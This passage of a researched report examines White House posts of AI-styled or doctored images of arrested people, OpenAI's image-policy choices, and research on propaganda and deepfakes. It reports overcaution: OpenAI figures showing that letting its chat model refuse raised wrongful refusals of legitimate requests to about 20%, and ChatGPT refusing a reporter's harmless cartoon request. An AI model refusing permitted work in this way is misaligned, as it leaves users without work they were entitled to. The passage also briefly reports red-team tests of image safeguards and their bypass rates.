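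Jang argued that a company notices the harm a picture might do much more easily than the jokes, ideas and small pleasures that a refusal prevents. In Jang's view, staff at an AI company should not decide what other people may create, and they should ask whether a request is dangerous or just not to their taste. Earlier rules had blocked requests to make a person in a picture look heavier, for example, which implied that being heavier was offensive.

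In OpenAI's own tests on requests for violent, abusive or hateful pictures, letting the chat model refuse raised the share of acceptable results from 91.4% to 95.2%. But it also raised the share of legitimate requests wrongly refused from about 8% to about 20%.

### An arrest photograph under those rules

If someone at the White House uploaded the photograph of Basora-Gonzalez and asked for a Ghibli-style version, OpenAI's rules allowed the style. At launch OpenAI barred edits of realistic photographs of children, but she was an adult, and neither the addendum nor Jang's post required consent from adults in photographs. The picture contained no gore, nudity or hate symbol.

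The closest rule was on harassment. OpenAI restricted "clearly harmful imagery with someone's likeness" but admitted that users could still bully people in ways only the victim would recognize. It became more permissive about such borderline cases and invited people to report abuse. The cartoon shows why the rule is hard to apply, since a request to redraw a photograph in a gentle style is the same whether the photograph shows a birthday or an arrest. In this case, the mockery came mostly from who published the result.

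In the same week, ChatGPT rejected a reporter's request for a cartoon about AI taking someone's job because the picture might seem to mock people affected by job losses, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025). If the White House did use ChatGPT, the software was less strict about a picture of a real woman in tears.

Jang wrote that anyone the models could depict would be able to opt out, whatever their status. This was fair in principle but useless to Basora-Gonzalez, who was in federal custody when OpenAI released the tool and had only two days to learn about it before the White House posted the image.

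A stricter rule would have had drawbacks too. Robertson was not sure that OpenAI should or could block such a picture, since a protester might have wanted the same one. Families of Mexico's disappeared use "Ghiblified" pictures to draw attention to their searches, according to an article in Design Observer. A ban on redrawing real people in terrible situations would also stop them.

By September 2026 OpenAI was more worried about realism. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warned that the new model could make more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political ones, and described a check that examines an uploaded picture and the user's instruction together for signs of a malicious edit. OpenAI also tested the model on a mixed group of requests designed to break its rules, which included "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". Between 1.5% and 1.7% of the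 requests in the whole group produced a forbidden picture that got past the safeguards, compared with 2.1% for the previous model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The new safeguards would probably still allow the cartoon. It is obviously a drawing, and of an arrest that really happened, so it is neither a convincing deepfake nor a fabrication. The joint check might detect the handcuffs and the tears, but an instruction to change the style is not obviously malicious. A reviewer could call the picture "compromising", a word OpenAI does not define. The document doesn't mention artists' or studios' styles, so it doesn't show whether the 2025 rule has changed.

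### OpenAI's silence

OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to the White House's use of the style. Neither it nor the White House immediately answered the Associated Press's question about how the picture was made, and The Week's *The backlash against ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli filter* later noted that OpenAI and Altman had both been silent. Wood's praise for "fan creations" was about the trend as a whole.

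Robertson thought that OpenAI could have distanced itself without blocking anything. In the column, Robertson drafted a statement for the company saying that it believes in artistic freedom but that the post does not reflect its values. Robertson acknowledged that OpenAI might have called this no different from someone using Photoshop offensively. Few people expect the makers of Photoshop to denounce every cruel picture made with it. But Altman had spent the week promoting the Ghibli style, and the White House was joining in.

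OpenAI could also have argued that nobody had shown the picture came from its software, but it was in a better position than anyone else to find out. In the addendum, it promised to attach data about a picture's origin to every file and to keep an internal tool for recognizing pictures its software had made. Such data often disappears when people post a picture on social media, and OpenAI has not said whether it used the tool to check this one. The company has since added an invisible watermark, which is harder to lose.

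Robertson attributed OpenAI's silence to the fact that criticizing a vindictive president is bad for business. Perrigo gave some of the background. Trump had announced a huge data center investment with Altman at his side in January 2025, and in March OpenAI asked the administration to shield AI companies from 781 proposed state laws. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and ran a competitor, was advising the president. These circumstances gave OpenAI a motive to keep quiet, but they are not evidence of what its executives were thinking. They may also have felt bound by Jang's principle that the company should not judge what users create. But that principle is a reason not to block a picture, and Robertson asked only that the company say it disapproved of one.

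## Mockery, propaganda and deception: the cartoon compared with later White House images

Houston Coley, the YouTuber who objected to the borrowed style, called the cartoon propaganda. In everyday speech the word often implies lying, but many researchers also use it for true messages.

*Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) defines propaganda as "the intentional manipulation of beliefs to achieve political ends". Propaganda has to circulate widely, but it need not be false. A propagandist can steer people's attention with accurate information, for example by reporting crimes by white citizens as "crime" and crimes by immigrants as "immigrant crime". Disinformation is misleading content designed to deceive. Misinformation also misleads, but the person spreading it may not intend to deceive. The three researchers coined "slopaganda" from "slop", slang for unwanted AI-generated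 content, to describe such content when people spread it to manipulate beliefs for political ends.

The cartoon is a poor example of disinformation. Agents did arrest Basora-Gonzalez, she did weep, and hardly anyone would mistake the drawing for a photograph. Viewers expect cartoonists to take liberties like the added flag and the officer's hard expression. Dorr's claim that Basora-Gonzalez had been "selling fentanyl" was more misleading than anything in the picture.

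The cartoon is slopaganda only in a loose sense. It was almost certainly AI-generated, but "unwanted" is a poor description of a post with 133,000 likes, unless it just means unrequested. Klincewicz and colleagues worry mostly about the speed and volume of AI content and about messages tailored to individual readers, whereas the White House showed everyone the same picture. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted at least 14 AI posts on the White House's X account between January and October 2025, too few to call mass production. Trump's personal Truth Social account came closer to mass production in May 2026, with at least 57 AI posts in three weeks, according to a Financial Times analysis in The Irish Times (2026).

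### Obvious and hidden uses of AI

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India about the use of AI in politics around the two countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees included fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India also influencers and political consultants. Many had expected large numbers of deceptive fakes but had seen few. The researchers sorted the AI portrayals of politicians by whether the creator made the use of AI obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile.

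| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | Soft fake: a cloned voice makes a candidate sing | Auth fake: a candidate has a speech dubbed into other languages |
| **Derogatory** | Deep roast: two opposition leaders' faces appear in a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfake: someone alters a speech to add a controversial statement |

Creators can make their use of AI obvious with a label or, more often, an exaggerated or cartoonish look. The cartoon's style does this, so it is a deep roast, although the researchers devised that category for mockery of politicians rather than prisoners.

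A picture can do harm even when its makers are open about using AI. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, told the researchers that his team had deliberately made a flattering picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would take it for real. He said that people who understood its message didn't care whether it was real. He was judging his own work, and the study did not measure how audiences reacted, but his account explains why someone might choose a cartoon for a serious political purpose. Indian creators also told the researchers that obvious fakes carried less legal and reputational risk.

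### Propaganda or political humor?

The best argument for calling the cartoon propaganda is that, of all the people ICE was arresting, the White House chose a woman with a fentanyl conviction. It posted her arrest twice, the second time in a style that people were eager to share. Each post could be accurate and still encourage the belief that immigration arrests are mostly arrests of serious criminals. That belief would have been wrong about a later operation in the Washington area, where ICE arrested 1,328 people in the first two weeks of August 2026 and fewer than 400 of them, about 30%, had criminal convictions or pending charges. The Jerusalem Post's *White House uses 'Magic School Bus' imagery in post boasting ICE deportations* attributes these figures to ICE sources who spoke to Fox News.

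The White House has also been open about wanting to persuade. In January 2026, a spokesperson said its account often posts memes "to effectively communicate our message", according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

Defenders can reply that political cartoonists have always simplified and ridiculed, and that a caricature manipulates nobody when everyone can see what it is and who published it. The White House argued along these lines in July 2025, when it posted that nothing in the Constitution says "we can't post banger memes". House Speaker Mike Johnson later defended an AI video of Trump dumping feces on protesters by saying the president was "using satire to make a point", Tuquero reported. If every joke with a political purpose is propaganda, the word covers most campaign humor and loses force as a criticism.

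This objection is fair when "propaganda" is used as an insult, but Klincewicz and colleagues say they are not taking a stance against propaganda as such. A joke can be propaganda, and Johnson practically concedes this with the defense that the satire was there to make a point. The cartoon probably qualifies as propaganda in the researchers' sense.

### The Labubu caricature

On 8 September 2025 the White House posted a caricature of Cristian Soto-Galeano, a Guatemalan man with dwarfism whom ICE had arrested in New Orleans. The image, titled "Deported Edition Labubu", imitated the packaging of Labubu dolls, a popular Chinese collectible. Latin Times described it as AI-generated and gave its caption as "Illegal alien sexual predator arrested by ICE. Deported!" ICE said that Soto-Galeano had served two years for indecent behavior with a juvenile, according to Particle.news' *White House Shares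 ‘Deported Edition’ Labubu Image of Arrested Migrant, Drawing Backlash*. Guatemala's government condemned the post as discriminatory.

This is also a deep roast, and it is harsher than the cartoon of Basora-Gonzalez. The joke depends on the man's small body, which has nothing to do with his crime or his immigration status. Turning him into a boxed toy also fits Haslam's concept of mechanistic dehumanization much better than the cartoon does.

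However, the caption's claim "Deported!" was probably false when posted. ICE announced the arrest the same day, so Soto-Galeano had almost certainly not been deported yet. Even an obviously artificial picture can misinform people through its text. The error here was about timing, and the White House may have meant the word as a boast about what would happen next.

### The altered arrest photograph

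On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP. She had helped lead a protest that interrupted a service at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, where an ICE official serves as a pastor. The White House posted a photograph in which she appeared to sob as an agent led her away. Journalists and a forensic expert established within hours that it was altered:

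1. They had an earlier version for comparison. At 10:21 that morning, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, with Levy Armstrong's face calm. The White House posted its version at 10:54, with no label or watermark to show that anyone had changed it.
2. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, laid one picture over the other for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. The officer's body and the background matched, and so did a pixelated blur over the officer's face. Since someone had added that blur to the photograph, the match makes it very unlikely that the White House had used a different shot from a moment when she really was crying.
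3. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, made a separate overlay and also concluded that the White House's version was manipulated, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.
4. Image searches found no copy of the tearful version older than the White House's post, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026).
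5. The next day, Levy Armstrong released her husband's video of the arrest. It lasts more than seven minutes and never shows her appearing to cry, as Brook and Raza (2026) reported in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*. In it, an agent who is filming her promises that the recording is "not going to be on Twitter".

The tears were false, but the evidence that someone used AI to add them is weaker. The Intercept ran the picture through SynthID, Google's system for detecting hidden marks that its AI tools leave in images. The first result indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later test classed it as authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. Farid thought AI was likely but could not tell how the edit was made, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

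In July 2025, the White House had already used AI to make Representative Jimmy Gomez appear to cry after he criticized immigration raids on California strawberry fields (Index on Censorship, 2025).

The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong differs in kind from the cartoon because it is false evidence about a real event. The arrest photographs of Basora-Gonzalez show her crying, but someone invented Levy Armstrong's tears and added them to what looked like a news picture. Under Daepp and colleagues' scheme, the altered photograph is a deepfake, assuming AI was involved. Farid made a similar distinction, calling the feces video "tasteless and disturbing" but not designed to deceive, and placing the Levy Armstrong picture "on the deceptive side".

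The edited picture is at least misinformation, because it misleads anyone who takes it at face value. Calling it disinformation requires showing an intent to deceive. The realistic edit and the missing label suggest such intent, but Noem had published the original only 33 minutes earlier, which makes a planned, lasting hoax less likely. The White House may not have cared who was fooled, but it left the picture unlabeled and answered questions about it with mockery, so disinformation is the more natural description.

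A false picture can also harm someone facing trial. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told CBS News that the post was prejudicing potential jurors. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defense attorney not involved in the case, told The Intercept that some people might read her apparent fear as guilt. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, doubted that any judge would impose a meaningful sanction for the post and considered the prosecution the greater outrage.

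### The White House's defense and the researchers' objections

Dorr addressed a reply on X to people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes" and ended it with "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Abigail Jackson, a White House spokeswoman, mocked people for asking whether the picture was digitally altered.

Dorr had given nearly the same reply about the cartoon, but it is less convincing here. Basora-Gonzalez had pleaded guilty to a serious drug offense, while Levy Armstrong was accused of disrupting a church service, had not been convicted, and was released the next day. Even a conviction would not have justified inventing evidence of her behavior, and calling the picture a meme does not tell viewers which parts are real.

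Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who founded an influencer marketing firm, made a fuller case for the approach in an interview for *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026). He said that people who spend a lot of time online will instantly recognize such a picture as a meme. Their grandparents may not, but because it looks real they will ask their children or grandchildren about it, and an angry reaction helps it spread further. His account of how to get attention is plausible, but he concedes that some people will be fooled at first and assumes that they will ask someone who knows better.

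David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the picture a "meme" seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the administration's earlier cartoons, and so avoid criticism for manipulated media. He found its purpose "much more ambiguous" than the cartoons'. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, said that such posts erode trust in the government, which has a responsibility to provide accurate information. Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA worried that other powerful people will see them as permission to share unlabeled fakes.

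Farid expected the damage to spread to the government's real pictures, asking why anyone should now believe its images of Venezuelan drug boats. There was already a small sign of this when the spokesperson, asked by NOTUS about the altered photograph, felt the need to add that pictures of ICE detainees Trump had shown reporters that week "were not digitally altered".

These objections are much weaker against the cartoon. It could coarsen public debate or make people think less of the White House, but it gives them little reason to doubt real photographs.

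### No measured effects

No published study appears to have measured how the cartoon, the Labubu caricature or the altered photograph affected trust in the government or opinions about immigration. The altered photograph had about 2.5 million views by the afternoon of the day it appeared, but nobody knows how many viewers believed it or later saw a correction.

Research on other material gives some reason for concern. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that corrections often fail to fully restore trust after people have believed AI-made political misinformation. It also describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Trump came close to recommending this tactic in September 2025. According to Tuquero, he dismissed a video of a bag falling from a White House window as AI, though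 an official had told Time that it showed a contractor at work. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

### Official posts up to late 2026

The White House kept borrowing from children's entertainment, though not always with AI. Around New Year 2026 it posted a Pixar-style meme about Somalis. A headline in The Independent, cited in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), identified the meme as AI. In early August the White House posted Spider-Man's hand shooting a web, followed by detainees covered in webbing and a line about "friendly neighborhood ICE agents" (Johnson, 2026, *Trump White House Uses Spider-Man Imagery To Promote ICE Deportations*). On 24 August it posted a picture of five immigrants aboard "The Magic Deportation Bus" with the teacher from the children's series *The Magic School Bus*. The Jerusalem Post called that picture photoshopped,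 and neither its report nor Johnson's says AI was involved.
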